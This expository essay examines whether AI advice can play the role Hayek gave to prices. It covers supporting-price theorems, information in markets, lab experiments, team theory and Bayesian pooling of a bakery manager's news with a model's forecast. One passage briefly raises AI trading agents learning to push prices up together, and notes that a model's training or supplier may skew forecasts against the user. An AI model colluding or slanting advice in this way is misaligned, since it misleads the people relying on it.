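In the second row, the first baker values the oven at no more than $1, and the second values it at at least $1. At a price of $1, the second baker is willing to buy and the first is content not to. An outsider who heard the conversation could work out this price, even though the bakers said only "low" and "I'll take it".

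The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose the procedure has chosen an allocation k*. What people have said rules out some possibilities about how much each of them values things, but leaves others open. For each person i and each alternative allocation k, define a price:

p(i, k) = the most that i could gain by moving from k* to k, given what everyone has said

At this price, person i would have no reason to prefer k to k*. The sum of everyone's prices for k is the total gain from switching to k when each person's values are as favourable to k as is consistent with their messages. Each person chooses their messages using only their own values and the earlier messages, so these values would have led to the same messages and the same choice of k*. If the sum were above zero, k* would be inefficient in that case. But the procedure always chooses an efficient allocation, so the sum is at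 most zero for every alternative, and no other allocation would bring in more money at these prices. The prices therefore meet both of Nisan and Segal's conditions for supporting prices.

The theorem is about a group that has to choose an allocation, such as who gets which goods. Each person knows how much every possible allocation is worth to them, and learning what others know would not change that value. People can compensate each other with money, so the aim is to maximize the total value. The procedure must do this in every case.

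Within those limits, the theorem holds even if everyone is honest. Segal concludes that prices are needed to combine what people know about their own wants and not, as many believe, to motivate people. He conjectures that markets and firms would still be recognisable in a world where nobody lied.

Supporting prices do not by themselves make people honest, however. Suppose the bakers have to pay the prices in the table, and the oven is worth $2 to the first baker. If this baker says "high", they either lose the oven or pay $2 for it, and gain nothing either way. If they say "low", they get it free when the second baker has no use for it. To remedy this, Nisan and Segal describe paying each person the total value that everyone else gets from the outcome. Each person then gains exactly when the group does, so no one has a reason to mislead the others. These payments are expensive, but the organiser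 can recover the cost by charging each person a fee that does not depend on what that person says.

The prices that the theorem guarantees may also take a lot of information to state. They can differ from person to person, and a bundle can have a different price from the sum of its parts. A baker may value two ovens together much more than separately. With 30 different items there are more than a billion possible bundles, and in general each one needs its own price. Nisan and Segal calculate that for 40 items and two bidders, guaranteeing a better result than selling everything as one lot would, in the worst case, require about 16 gigabytes of messages, which would take a typist 164 years to enter. One price per item is enough when the items are substitutes, which roughly means that a higher price for one never makes people want less of another. One price is enough for tin, Hayek's example,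 because one tonne is much like the next and a cannery can buy a little more or a little less.

A procedure that only has to work almost every time may need no supporting prices. Segal gives an example, shown here with invented figures. Two business partners have to choose a shop name from a million possibilities. Each likes about 100 of the names, or one in 10,000, and their tastes are unrelated, so there is only a 1% chance that at least one name pleases both. If one partner picks a name they like, the result is almost always as good as possible, and identifying that name takes 20 yes-or-no signals (bits). Using prices to prove that no name pleases both would take more than 140 bits, even if the proof only had to succeed half the time. Segal suggests that this may help explain why firms let managers make decisions instead of running an internal market for everything.

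The theorem also doesn't cover the bakery manager's question, which is how likely the loaves are to sell out. The manager and the model have different evidence about this, not different preferences. Segal points out that when an object is worth the same to everyone, any allocation of it is efficient, so people can find an efficient one without exchanging any information. Nisan and Segal's result therefore gives no reason to think that a person and a model must produce a price to reach the pooled estimate. Economists use models of financial markets to study the separate question of whether a price can combine evidence about a shared fact.

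### When a price reveals what traders know

In 1976, Sanford Grossman analysed a market for a risky asset in which each trader has a private, imprecise estimate of the asset's future value. Traders with high estimates want to buy and those with low estimates want to sell, so the price depends on the average of all the estimates. Traders who understand this can work out the average from the price. Suppose 100 traders make estimates that are typically wrong by $10, with independent errors that follow a bell curve. The average is then typically wrong by only $1, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates. In this model, the price reveals everything relevant that the traders collectively know.

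The result is close to what Hayek hoped for, but a trader who can see the average has no further use for their own estimate. If all traders ignore their own estimates, it is hard to see how those estimates get into the price. The model describes the point at which nobody wants to trade any further, but it doesn't explain how the market gets there.

Sometimes a price reveals nothing about what traders know. Segal describes an example by Joan Feigenbaum and colleagues in which two traders each see the result of their own fair coin toss and can trade a ticket that pays a dollar if the two coins match. Whichever result a trader sees, the other coin is equally likely to match it or not, so the ticket is worth 50 cents to them. The price can therefore stay at 50 cents however the coins land, although the traders could work out the ticket's exact value if each said "heads" or "tails". A second ticket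 that paid out if the first coin landed heads would help, because the first trader would know exactly what it was worth.

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed in 1980 that there is a deeper difficulty when information costs money. In their model, part of an asset's return is something that traders can find out by paying a cost *c*, and the rest is unpredictable. Traders who don't pay can still watch the price. The paradox goes as follows:

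1. Suppose that some traders pay for the information, and that nothing except information affects the price.
2. They buy when the news is good and sell when it is bad, until the price fully reflects the news.
3. Everyone else can now read the news from the price, and can invest just as well without paying.
4. Each trader who paid would therefore do better to stop paying, so the situation cannot last.
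5. Suppose instead that nobody pays. The price then reveals nothing about the news.
6. If the information is cheap enough, a single trader who bought it would have an advantage over everyone else. Somebody will pay, so this situation cannot last either.

A market whose prices reveal everything thus has no stable state. Grossman and Stiglitz resolve the paradox by adding noise, such as changes in supply that have nothing to do with the news. When the price rises, traders who haven't paid can't be sure whether the news is good or the asset has merely become scarcer. This leaves the informed traders enough of an advantage to cover their costs. The share of the purchasable information that the price fails to reveal is

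1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) ÷ n

Here ρ is the correlation between the price and the information, *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variance of the part of the return that traders can find out divided by the variance of the part that nobody can. If *n* is 4 and 2*ac* is 0.34, the price fails to reveal about 10% of the information. If the cost *c* doubles, that share rises to about 24%.

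The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula for how much the price reveals. Extra noise makes it more profitable to be informed, so more traders pay for the information, and their trades exactly cancel the effect of the extra noise. When there is very little noise, hardly anyone pays for the information or trades.

The paradox is a conflict between two functions that Hayek gives to prices. The better a price reveals what people have found out, the less they gain from finding it out. The conflict is mild when information is cheap and disappears when it is free, but Grossman and Stiglitz, citing Hayek, point out that prices are important only because information is costly.

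### Markets in the laboratory

In a real market, nobody knows exactly what each trader knows, so it is hard to tell how much of that knowledge the price reflects. Economists can avoid this problem by creating small laboratory markets in which they choose what information each trader gets.

Vernon Smith began running such experiments with students in the 1950s. He gave each buyer a card with the most they could pay for a unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card with the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. The students called out bids and offers, and after a few rounds they were usually trading close to the price at which supply matched demand. Suppose four buyers have limits of $10, $8, $6 and $4, and four sellers have limits of $3, $5, $7 and $9. At any price between $6 and $7, two units change hands and the traders gain $10 between them, the most possible, though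 none of them could have calculated this from their own card.

Smith's students did not have to learn any facts from the price, because each of them already knew what the good was worth to them. His experiments therefore show that a market can compress information and coordinate plans, but not that it can pool evidence. Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder tested whether it can pool evidence in an experiment published in 1982. They told some traders what a security would pay, and the others learned to infer it from the trading. This was still a fairly easy test, because some traders already had the whole answer.

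*Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988) reports a harder test, in which Plott and Sunder divided the information about a security's payoff among the traders. The payoff depended on which of three states (X, Y or Z) the experimenters had drawn. If the state was Y, they told some traders "not X" and the others "not Z". Only the two hints together identify the state.

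An example with invented payoffs shows how the experiment can test whether a market pools traders' hints. Suppose the three states are equally likely and the security pays $1 in X, $2 in Y and $6 in Z. The true state is Y. Traders who know only that it is not X expect an average of $4, and those who know only that it is not Z expect $1.50. If traders rely on their own hints, the first group will bid the price up towards $4. If the market pools the hints, the price will settle at $2. This can happen only if the first group notices how eager the others are to sell and works out why.

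Plott and Sunder ran three series of markets, and the theory predicted that all three would pool the information equally well. Two of them did. In one, the security was worth the same to every trader in any given state. In the other, its value differed from trader to trader, but the experimenters replaced it with a set of tickets, one for each state, that paid out only if that state occurred. In the third series, traders had different payoffs and only a single security to trade, and these markets pooled very little of the information.

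The set of tickets plausibly helped because traders can act on what they know without having to think about anyone else. Those who know that the state is not X can sell the X ticket, and those who know that it is not Z can sell the Z ticket. Both prices fall, which leaves the Y ticket. When a single security is worth different amounts to different people, its price combines what they know with what they want, and nobody can separate the two. A high price could mean that one state has occurred, or that another has occurred which pays some traders well.

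Later work makes the successes look less secure. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment and could not reproduce the result. From the combined evidence, they judged it very unlikely that traders under the 1988 conditions pool their information rather than rely on their own hints. Prices did reliably pool the information in a new design that combined features of the original markets. They concluded that such pooling is "fragile". Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025) read the laboratory evidence more favourably. They cite several experiments in which prices revealed the true state although each trader had only imprecise information, but they add that how well this works may depend on the setting. A market can pool evidence, but it doesn't do so just because the participants know different things and have money at stake, and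 the design of what they trade matters a great deal.

### Two senses of "price-like"

Prices have several functions, so a mechanism can be more or less like a price. The weak sense of "price-like" requires only a public number that each party can revise, such as a forecast for tomorrow on the bakery's shared screen. The model enters 90%, and the manager, who has heard about the street closure, lowers it to 75%. The model can then revise it again. The number summarises both contributions so far, and the people who order the flour and plan the shifts can rely on it without knowing about the closure. It can also reflect a hunch that the manager cannot explain. But the manager faces no penalty for a careless change, and nobody earns anything by finding out more.

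In the strong sense, whoever revises the number also gains or loses by the result. For example, the manager could sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the loaves sell out. If they do, the manager loses 10 cents, and if they don't, the manager keeps the 90 cents. A manager who correctly puts the chance at 75% gains 15 cents on average, while one who lowers the figure without good reason tends to lose money. Prediction markets and scoring rules, which pay forecasters according to their accuracy, do the same thing more systematically.

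Such stakes give people a reason to be careful, and perhaps to look for information they would otherwise have ignored. They do not guarantee that the price will match the estimate people would reach by pooling their information. The two traders who each saw a coin have money at stake, yet the price of their ticket can stay at 50 cents. They would learn more by telling each other what they saw.

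## How a person advised by one model differs from a market

The bakery manager and the model can exchange information directly, which strangers trading butter rarely do. They also only have to decide how much to bake tomorrow. A market has to coordinate thousands of people who never meet and want different things, so the bakery may need much less from a substitute for prices.

### One decision instead of many plans

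The price of butter coordinates the separate plans of bakeries, restaurants and dairies. Coordination is the function of a price that the manager and the model can most easily do without, because they have a single plan and need only a shared screen to show it to the rest of the staff.

Prices also give the manager different information from the model's advice. A price measures scarcity, meaning how much other people would give up to have something, while the advice is about what is likely or what it would be best to do. The manager needs both. Suppose an extra batch costs $60 to bake, and brings in $100 if the ordinary loaves sell out and nothing if they don't. (The figures in this section are invented too.) Baking it is profitable on average if the chance of selling out is above 60%. The prices of flour, labour and bread set that threshold, and the model's estimate helps the manager judge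 whether tomorrow's chance is above it. If more expensive flour raised the cost of the batch to $80, the threshold would rise to 80% even if the forecast stayed the same. The manager therefore still has the prices Hayek described for everything the bakery buys and sells, but has no price for the chance of selling out.

### Why the manager needs reasons

A cannery can decide how much tin to use this week without knowing the reasons behind the price, because it gets the cost of tin from the price and the value of another can of fruit from its own records. The manager's news about the street and the model's estimate, however, are both evidence about the same quantity, so the manager has to know whether the estimate already reflects the news.

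If nothing in the model's records reflects the closure or its causes, the closure cuts the odds of selling out to a third of what they were. An estimate of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) falls to 75% (3 to 1), and the extra batch is still worth baking. Suppose instead that the model already has the city's list of closures and gives 75% for that reason. A manager who doesn't know this, and can't tell it from the figure alone, might cut the odds again, get 50%, and cancel a batch that would have made money on average.

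People who buy shares on a piece of news have the same problem as the manager, because other traders may have already acted on the news, so the price may already reflect it. Hayek chose the easier case, the cannery. The manager doesn't need to know fully how the model works, only whether its estimate already includes the closure.

### Rivals, losses and unstated knowledge

Unlike a trader, the model owns nothing and so has nothing to lose by a bad estimate, and it has no rival in the bakery. Gains and losses give traders a reason to be both honest and diligent. If the manager and the model share a goal, neither has to be paid to be honest, but the manager may still need a reason to be diligent. Somebody has to read the notices taped to the lamp posts, and a manager with a share of the profit is more likely to do it.

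An estimate can also prompt the manager to look for more information, even if nobody is rewarded for finding it. If the estimate is 62%, just above the threshold, a phone call to the city could reverse the decision, but at 99% hardly any news could. This covers part of what Hayek called discovery, but not the experiments of a rival bakery, which may try something neither the manager nor the model would have thought of.

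The bakery closely resembles a market in that a manager who senses that tomorrow will be slow can override the model without explaining why, just as the pastry cook could order a favourite butter without giving a reason. Although the manager needs some reasons from the model, requiring a written reason for every override would block overrides that rest on knowledge the manager cannot state.

The cook's purchase adds to demand and so affects a price that others see, while the manager's override changes only the next day's baking unless the shop records it and someone uses the record. The cook also loses money by making a mistake, but a salaried manager may not.

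### Team theory

Economists have a theory for people who want the same thing but know different things. Jacob Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, proposed starting the study of organisations with the team, a particularly simple kind. He and Roy Radner developed the theory in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. In an early application, *Some Team Models of a Sales Organization*, McGuire (1961) modelled the sales force of a wholesale bakery, whose drivers visited their customers every day and tried to supply each with the right amount of bread.

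Since the members share a goal, they need no reward for telling the truth. The remaining problem is to choose who should tell whom what, and which rule each member should follow with the information they have. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, contrasts this with the older literature on prices. Economists in that literature looked for procedures that reach the best possible allocation and, among those, for the ones that need the fewest messages. They would not accept even a slightly worse allocation to reduce the number of messages. Team theorists take a limited amount of communication as given and study how well the members can do with it. They also let the members use probabilities, such as how often a delivery runs short.

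Arrow's example has any number of members. A version with two could be a bakery that sells filled rolls at lunchtime. The manager controls the rolls, and the model, which runs the kitchen's stock system, controls the fillings. Each morning the manager sees how many good rolls came out of the oven, and the model records how many portions of filling arrived. The two numbers are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100. A filled roll earns $1. A plain roll or a separate portion of filling earns 30 cents. Each member has to decide how much to set aside for filled rolls, and anything set aside without a match is wasted.

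Arrow proves that without communication each member should set aside everything up to a fixed ceiling, and that the ceiling should be the same for both. Call it *c*, as a fraction of 100. Raising it slightly earns $1 per unit if both members have more than *c*, which happens with probability (1 − c)². It costs 30 cents for each member who has more than *c*, or 0.6 × (1 − c) on average. The best ceiling balances the two:

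(1 − c)² = 0.6(1 − c), so c = 0.4

Each member should set aside at most 40 units and sell the rest separately. The rule can be compared with others by how much it earns, on average, beyond what the bakery would make by selling everything separately:

| What the members do | Average extra earnings per day |
|---|---|
| Each sets aside everything, with no messages | $3.33 |
| Each sets aside at most 40, with no messages | $6.93 |
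| The manager sets aside at most 57 and reports the number; the model matches it as far as it can | $9.25 |
| Both report their supplies and set aside the smaller number | $13.33 |

A better rule doubles the gain without any messages. The manager's report then adds $2.32 a day, so it is worth sending only if it takes less than that in the manager's time. The report also changes the manager's own rule, although the manager learns nothing by sending it. The model will no longer waste fillings on rolls that don't exist, so the manager can risk more rolls, and the ceiling rises from 40 to 57. Team theorists therefore choose messages and rules together.

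The same reasoning applies when the manager alone decides and the model only advises. Suppose the model can send either a recommendation or a probability. With a threshold of 60%, it recommends the extra batch at both 90% and 70%. A manager who knows about the closure needs to tell these two evenings apart, because the closure lowers 90% to 75%, which still justifies the batch, but lowers 70% to about 44%, which does not. The manager can't tell them apart from the recommendation alone. The recommendation would be enough for a manager who never knew anything the model didn't.

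Price-like numbers can be useful inside a team. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, studied one manager who allocates a scarce resource among several enterprises. The manager announces a price, each enterprise replies with the quantity it would want at that price, and everyone then acts. In their model, this single exchange does as well as having the enterprises send the manager complete reports on their production. As the number of enterprises grows, its result also gets proportionally closer to what the team could achieve if every member knew everything. Both results depend on a quadratic form of production, and the second concerns large teams, so it gives no guarantee for a pair.

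Groves and Radner set incentives aside and ask the reader to picture each manager as a computer that an engineer programs. The price is still worth sending because it is a short message that contains what the enterprises need. But it no longer works as an incentive, since there is no single price at which the enterprises' best decisions also maximise their profits. The price's usefulness as a message is a reason to want a similar number between a person and a model, even if it is price-like only in the weak sense, with no money at stake.

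People don't easily find the best arrangement on their own. In *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, researchers asked sixty business and government executives to design an information system for an imaginary sugar plantation. Few calculated anything, and only 10% recommended the theory's optimal solution. If a bakery installs a model and leaves the staff to work out how to use it, they probably won't find the best rule either.

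### When the goal is not shared

In a 2006 survey, *Organization Structure*, the economist Thomas Marschak compared the members of a team to "well-programmed robots". A model may seem to fit this description better than any person, but someone other than the person it advises programmed it. If a flour wholesaler supplied the bakery's model and earned more when the bakery baked more, the wholesaler could gain from forecasts that were slightly too high. A model's training can also conflict with its user's goals without anyone intending harm. Developers train many models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people don't always prefer the most accurate answer.

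The manager may not share the goal either. A manager whose bonus depends on how little bread is thrown away has a reason to exaggerate the effect of a closed street. Knowledge Problem's blog post *Hayek had one agent in mind* argues that AI systems that act on people's behalf move Hayek's problem into principal–agent relationships rather than solving it. In such a relationship, one party acts for another and may know more or want something else. The bakery has at least two of these relationships, because the owner relies on the manager and the manager relies on the model.

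Shared interests are not always enough. Radner's definition also requires common beliefs. If the manager thinks that closures ruin trade and the model's past data suggest that they barely matter, the two can draw different conclusions from the same news even if both are honest. *Decision Making and Implementation in Teams*, by Blanes i Vidal and Möller, describes another difficulty, which arises when team members share a goal but must each work to carry out the decision. Members who learn something unfavourable about the team's preferred project may keep quiet to avoid discouraging the others. The team can then go ahead with a project that every member privately knows to be the worse one. A model can't be discouraged, but a manager who has already talked the bakers into an early start might well keep quiet about the street to avoid discouraging them.

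When goals differ, payments become useful again. Groves and Radner cite a result by Groves that suitable definitions of profit can lead self-interested managers to follow the team's rules. The bakery could reward its manager this way. Paying the model would achieve nothing, so the incentive has to be given to the company that builds or supplies it.

### Sunstein on talking, trading and algorithms

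The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has applied Hayek's ideas to groups and to algorithms. In *Hayekian Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein (2021) argues that the price system is powerful because it collects what everyone knows and imposes the right incentives. His earlier book *Infotopia* (2006) uses both ideas to compare deliberation with prediction markets. When a group talks, members often keep back what they alone know. They may take the others' confidence as a sign that they are mistaken, or fear looking foolish. The discussion then dwells on facts that most of them already knew. In a prediction market, by contrast, people can profit from knowing what the others do not.

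Part of Sunstein's argument applies to the bakery. Fear of looking foolish does not affect the model's forecast, but a manager who sees a probability of 90% may assume that it already accounts for conditions on the street and say nothing. With only two parties involved, a market is a more elaborate solution than necessary. The bakery could have the manager write down anything unusual about tomorrow before seeing the forecast. Sunstein's argument is stronger when there are many people to ask and some would rather not answer.

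Sunstein accepts that prices can reflect consumers' limited attention and unrealistic optimism. His essay *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) argues that algorithms can often reduce such errors because they are less biased than people and less "noisy", meaning that they treat like cases more alike. For example, compared with an algorithm, judges deciding on bail give too much weight to the current offence and the defendant's mugshot, and doctors deciding whom to test for a heart attack give too much weight to current symptoms.

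Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, replies that the theory largely holds but that empirical and technical limits matter in practice. Hayek's argument supports a more basic reply, which is that Sunstein's examples concern how well people use recorded information, such as the large files that courts and hospitals keep on past cases. An algorithm that reads the bakery's sales records without bias or noise still cannot find the street closure in them. Sunstein's evidence is therefore a good reason to distrust a manager's reading of the records, but it has little bearing on what the manager knows that the records don't contain.

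### Large models as social technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues group models such as chatbots with markets and bureaucracies. They argue that all three let people use information that others have gathered by producing "lossy" summaries, from which nobody can recover the original detail. A price summarises how people use and value resources, and a language model summarises an enormous body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. On this view, the manager has two Hayekian summaries, one of what other people will pay and one of what they have written or done.

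The comparison explains why a single model can be so useful to someone who will never read what went into it. But it rests mainly on compression, and a price also changes when someone acts on new knowledge. In *AI as social technology*, Farrell and Shalizi point out that developers rarely update the largest language models because training them is so expensive. They add that models trained to do well on average do worse in rare situations, and may give no sign that they are in one. A closed street is one such situation. If the manager bought less flour because of it, the miller would notice. Typing the news into a chatbot may improve its answer to the manager at once, but it won't change the forecast that the café next door gets.

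Farrell and colleagues also reject the idea that large models are best seen as intelligent agents. Their position was easier to defend when people mostly used the models to produce text. Companies now use the same models to build agents with authority to act, and these agents raise a different doubt about whether the models resemble a market.

### Asymmetric understanding

Hayek's traders know different things, but they broadly understand one another. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the central bankers' meeting at Jackson Hole, Brunnermeier (2026) considers what happens if that stops being true. Under ordinary asymmetric information, one party knows a fact that the other lacks, but both could describe it in the same terms, so the first could close the gap by stating it. Brunnermeier uses "asymmetric understanding" for a deeper gap, in which an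 AI agent can predict how people will respond much better than they can predict what it will do. The agent may act on learned concepts that nobody can translate into human ones, in which case people cannot check its goals from the outside either.

This matters for prices because traders learn from a price by working backwards. In his slides, Brunnermeier writes the price as a function of what the traders know:

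P = f(information of all traders)

To recover the information from P, one needs some idea of *f*, how traders turn what they know into orders. If people buy butter when they expect a shortage, a rise in its price suggests that a shortage is coming. If AI agents do the buying by a rule that nobody can state, the same rise could instead come from a pattern unrelated to butter, or from agents that have learned to push prices up together. Brunnermeier presents this as a danger to prepare for rather than as a forecast. Saphir, a journalist who reported on the talk, quotes him calling it a "tail scenario", and he writes in his paper that the advantages of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

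The economist Raghuram Rajan discussed the paper at the same meeting. In his *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, he asks whether people are any easier to explain or better aligned than AI systems. He also doubts that the contest will be between people and AI, since both sides may be people using AI. People in finance already deal with parties they don't understand. Lenders demand collateral from such borrowers, and investors want fund managers to have some of their own money at risk. Rajan adds that research may make the models easier to interpret.

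Collateral doesn't help the bakery manager much, because the model has nothing to pledge. But the manager has an easier task than a trader who tries to work out everything behind a price. Brunnermeier accepts that one can often learn which inputs influenced a model's output, or what change would have altered it, even without understanding its internal mechanism. If the model accepts information about the street closure as input, the manager can enter that the street will be open, then that it will be closed, and compare both results with the original estimate. If "open" raises the estimate and "closed" doesn't change it, the original probably accounted for the closure already. If only "closed" changes it, the original probably didn't. If neither changes it, the model isn't using the fact, and the manager has to decide how far to adjust the estimate.

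## How much weight the person's context should get

The manager can use Bayes' theorem to combine news of the street closure with the model's 90% estimate, but has to know how strongly a closure predicts a slow day and how much the model's estimate already accounts for it.

### Solving the bakery example

The street closes on 10% of the days when the loaves sell out and on 30% of other days, so the likelihood ratio (the first figure divided by the second) is one third. If the model's data contain nothing related to the closure, a closure lowers its 9 to 1 odds of a sellout to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

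Counting days gives the same answer. Of 1,000 days with an estimate of 90%, the loaves sell out on 900. The street closes on 90 of those 900 days and on 30 of the other 100. The loaves therefore sell out on 90 of the 120 days with a closure, or 75%.

A manager who knew about the closure but had not seen the model's estimate would start from the bakery's usual even odds and arrive at 1 to 3, or 25%. Averaging this with the model's 90% gives the wrong answer, 57.5%. The extra batch is worth baking whenever the chance is above 60%, so a manager who used that figure would cancel a batch that earns $15 on average.

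The 25% is the chance of selling out on a typical day with a closure, but the sales records show that tomorrow is not typical. The manager contributes knowledge of the closure, but the 25% combines that knowledge with an assumption about ordinary days, which the model's estimate has already improved on.

The manager doesn't need to know the exact likelihood ratio to decide. A threshold of 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1, so the batch is still worthwhile unless the closure cuts the odds by a factor of more than six. The manager only has to judge whether closures are more than six times as common on slow days as on days when the loaves sell out.

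If the model's data already include the city's closure notice, the 90% takes account of it and should stand.

Now suppose the street stays open and the manager has heard instead that the hotel next door is full, which by itself would point to a 70% chance of selling out. From even odds, that makes the news 7/3 times as likely on days when the loaves sell out as on other days. If it is independent of the model's evidence, the pooled estimate is

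9/1 × 7/3 = 21/1, or about 95%

This is higher than both 90% and 70%. Averaging would give 80%, and so would lower the forecast in response to good news.

The general formula divides by the usual odds, because both estimates already include them:

pooled odds = model's odds × person's odds ÷ usual odds

At this bakery the usual odds are 1 to 1, so dividing by them changes nothing. At a bakery that sells out on 80% of days, an estimate of 70% would be below the usual rate, so the formula would lower the model's 90% to 84%.

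The manager should therefore adjust the model's estimate for any information the model lacks, rather than average it with their own. Averaging suits repeated measurements of the same thing. If two clerks count the same trays and get 98 and 102, 100 is a sensible guess, because both clerks had the same evidence and their counts differ only through mistakes.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves a related result about compromises. The benchmark is strict because it is whichever of the two original estimates turned out closer to the truth in each case. On a yes-or-no question, no estimate between the two can beat it. If the loaves sell out, 90% was better than anything between 70% and 90%, and if they don't, 70% was. Only an estimate outside that range, such as 95%, could beat the benchmark.

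But this benchmark relies on hindsight, and even a perfect reasoner can fail to meet it. On days like the one with the full hotel, the pooled estimate has an average squared error of 0.043, while the benchmark's is 0.032. Complementarity, which compares average errors over all cases, is a fairer standard for the bakery.

### Conditional independence and shared information

The 75% figure assumes that closures are as informative on days when the model gives 90% as they are in general. Statisticians call this conditional independence, meaning that among days with the same outcome, the model's estimate gives no clue about whether the street is closed. The estimate and the closure are still related overall, because both are connected with sales. The street closes on 20% of all days but on only 12% of the days with an estimate of 90%.

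The assumption fails if the manager's news overlaps with the model's data. Suppose that the data include bus diversions, which often accompany closures. The model gives a lower estimate when there is a diversion, so a day with a closure and a diversion reaches 90% only if other signs are unusually good. A closure is then weaker evidence against the 90%. The table shows how this might work out over 1,000 days with an estimate of 90%. (The figures are invented, as are those for the shops below.)

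| What the model's data include | Closures on the 900 days when loaves sell out | Closures on the other 100 days | Chance of selling out if the street is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to closures | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Bus diversions | 90 | 15 | 86% |
| The city's list of closures | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The manager's news and the model's estimate are the same in every row. Only the shared information differs.

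In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) study a method by Kerrigan and colleagues that assumes the person's and the model's predictions are conditionally independent given the outcome. The method estimates from past results how often the person makes each prediction under each outcome, and uses this to adjust the model's probabilities. For example, a manager might predict a sell-out on 80% of the days when the loaves do sell out and on 20% of the others. When the manager predicts a sell-out, the method multiplies the model's odds by four, which raises a probability of 90% to 97%. But if the manager only looked at the sales records, and the model had already extracted everything in them, the probability should stay at 90%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the method makes this mistake whenever the model is the best possible predictor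 from the shared data and the person's predictions are at all informative.

They also tested the method on images of skin lesions, using other statistical models to simulate the people. The combination worked best with the best-calibrated image model when the simulated person had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, but it was most accurate with the worst-calibrated one when the simulated person had the same images as the model. In a test with 145 real people who classified everyday images, the best-calibrated model never produced the best combination. A better-calibrated model can therefore make the combined prediction worse if the method counts shared information twice.

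Amin and colleagues analyze what happens when a person always treats the model's evidence as independent of their own. If there is little overlap, the person still gains from the advice. With a moderate overlap, a weak model makes the person's decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. With a large overlap, one of the two should always decide alone, the person while the model is weak and the model once it is strong. A better model doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. If it draws more information from the same pool of sources, the share that the person already has stays about the same.

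### The broken leg

A person can ignore most of these complications if they know a fact that practically settles the question, as in Meehl's example of the cinema-goer with a broken leg. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that the man will go, and that a freshly broken leg is 500 times as common among men who stay at home as among those who go. The odds that he will go then fall from 9:1 to about 1:56, a chance of less than 2%. If the ratio were only 100, the chance would still be below 10%. Overriding the formula is safe here because anyone can check the fact, and its effect is so large that the formula's other inputs hardly matter.

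The street closure is much weaker evidence, since the loaves will probably still sell out. A manager who treated every piece of local news as being as decisive as a broken leg would override the model far too often.

Research on expert judgement gives some reason to worry about giving a person's context much weight. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies that compared people's predictions with those of a formula, on subjects such as medical diagnosis, success in training and parole violations. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the people in 8, while the other 64 showed little difference. Yet in most of the studies the people had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more than the people.

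In a 1943 study, for example, counsellors and a formula each predicted the grades of first-year college students. The formula used only an aptitude test and the students' school grades. The counsellors had both of these, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about each student and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

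These studies tested how well people combine a lot of evidence in their heads. They did not test whether people can improve a formula's estimate by adjusting it for one fact it lacks, so they don't show that the counsellors' interviews were worthless. But they suggest that the manager should start from the 90% and adjust it, instead of treating it as one consideration among many in a fresh judgement.

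### Why no fixed rule is safe

Sometimes the manager has only two numbers, their own estimate and the model's, and doesn't know what evidence either is based on. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) asked whether any rule can combine such numbers safely.

Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes-or-no questions. The person and the model each give a calibrated probability, and each would predict "yes" above 50% and "no" below it. A rule turns the two probabilities into a single prediction, always the same one for the same pair. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the *less* accurate party, whatever the cases. This is a low standard, since a reliable rule need not improve on either party. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same party. Averaging is therefore not reliable,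 and neither is following whichever party is more confident.

Fifteen evenings at each of two shops show why:

| Person's estimate | Model's estimate | Evenings | Sold out at the hill shop | Sold out at the harbour shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 40% | 40% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 40% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | 90% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The person's and the model's estimates are all calibrated at both shops. At the hill shop, for example, the loaves sell out on nine of the ten evenings when the person gives 90%, and on two of the five evenings when the person gives 40%.

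At the hill shop, the person alone and the model alone are each right on 12 of the 15 evenings. On the two evenings when they disagree, averaging their estimates gives a 65% chance of a sell-out, but loaves are left over both times, so averaging is right on only 11 evenings. A rule learned from the shop's past results would predict leftover loaves whenever the two disagree, and would be right on 13. If the shop baked the extra batch whenever the estimate favoured it, it would earn $300 from those batches over the 15 evenings by following either the person or the model, $240 by averaging and $360 by using the learned rule.

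At the harbour shop, each party is again right on 12 evenings, but averaging is right on 13 and the hill shop's rule on only 11. The manager can't tell from the estimates which shop's pattern applies, because that depends on what happens when the person and the model disagree, which calibration doesn't show. The person's 90% estimates are right nine times in ten overall, but at the hill shop they are never right when the model gives 40%.

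The formula for pooling odds does no better at the hill shop. Loaves sell out there on 11 of the 15 evenings, so the usual odds are 11 to 4, and the formula gives a 69% chance of selling out when the two estimates disagree. The formula fails because they aren't conditionally independent.

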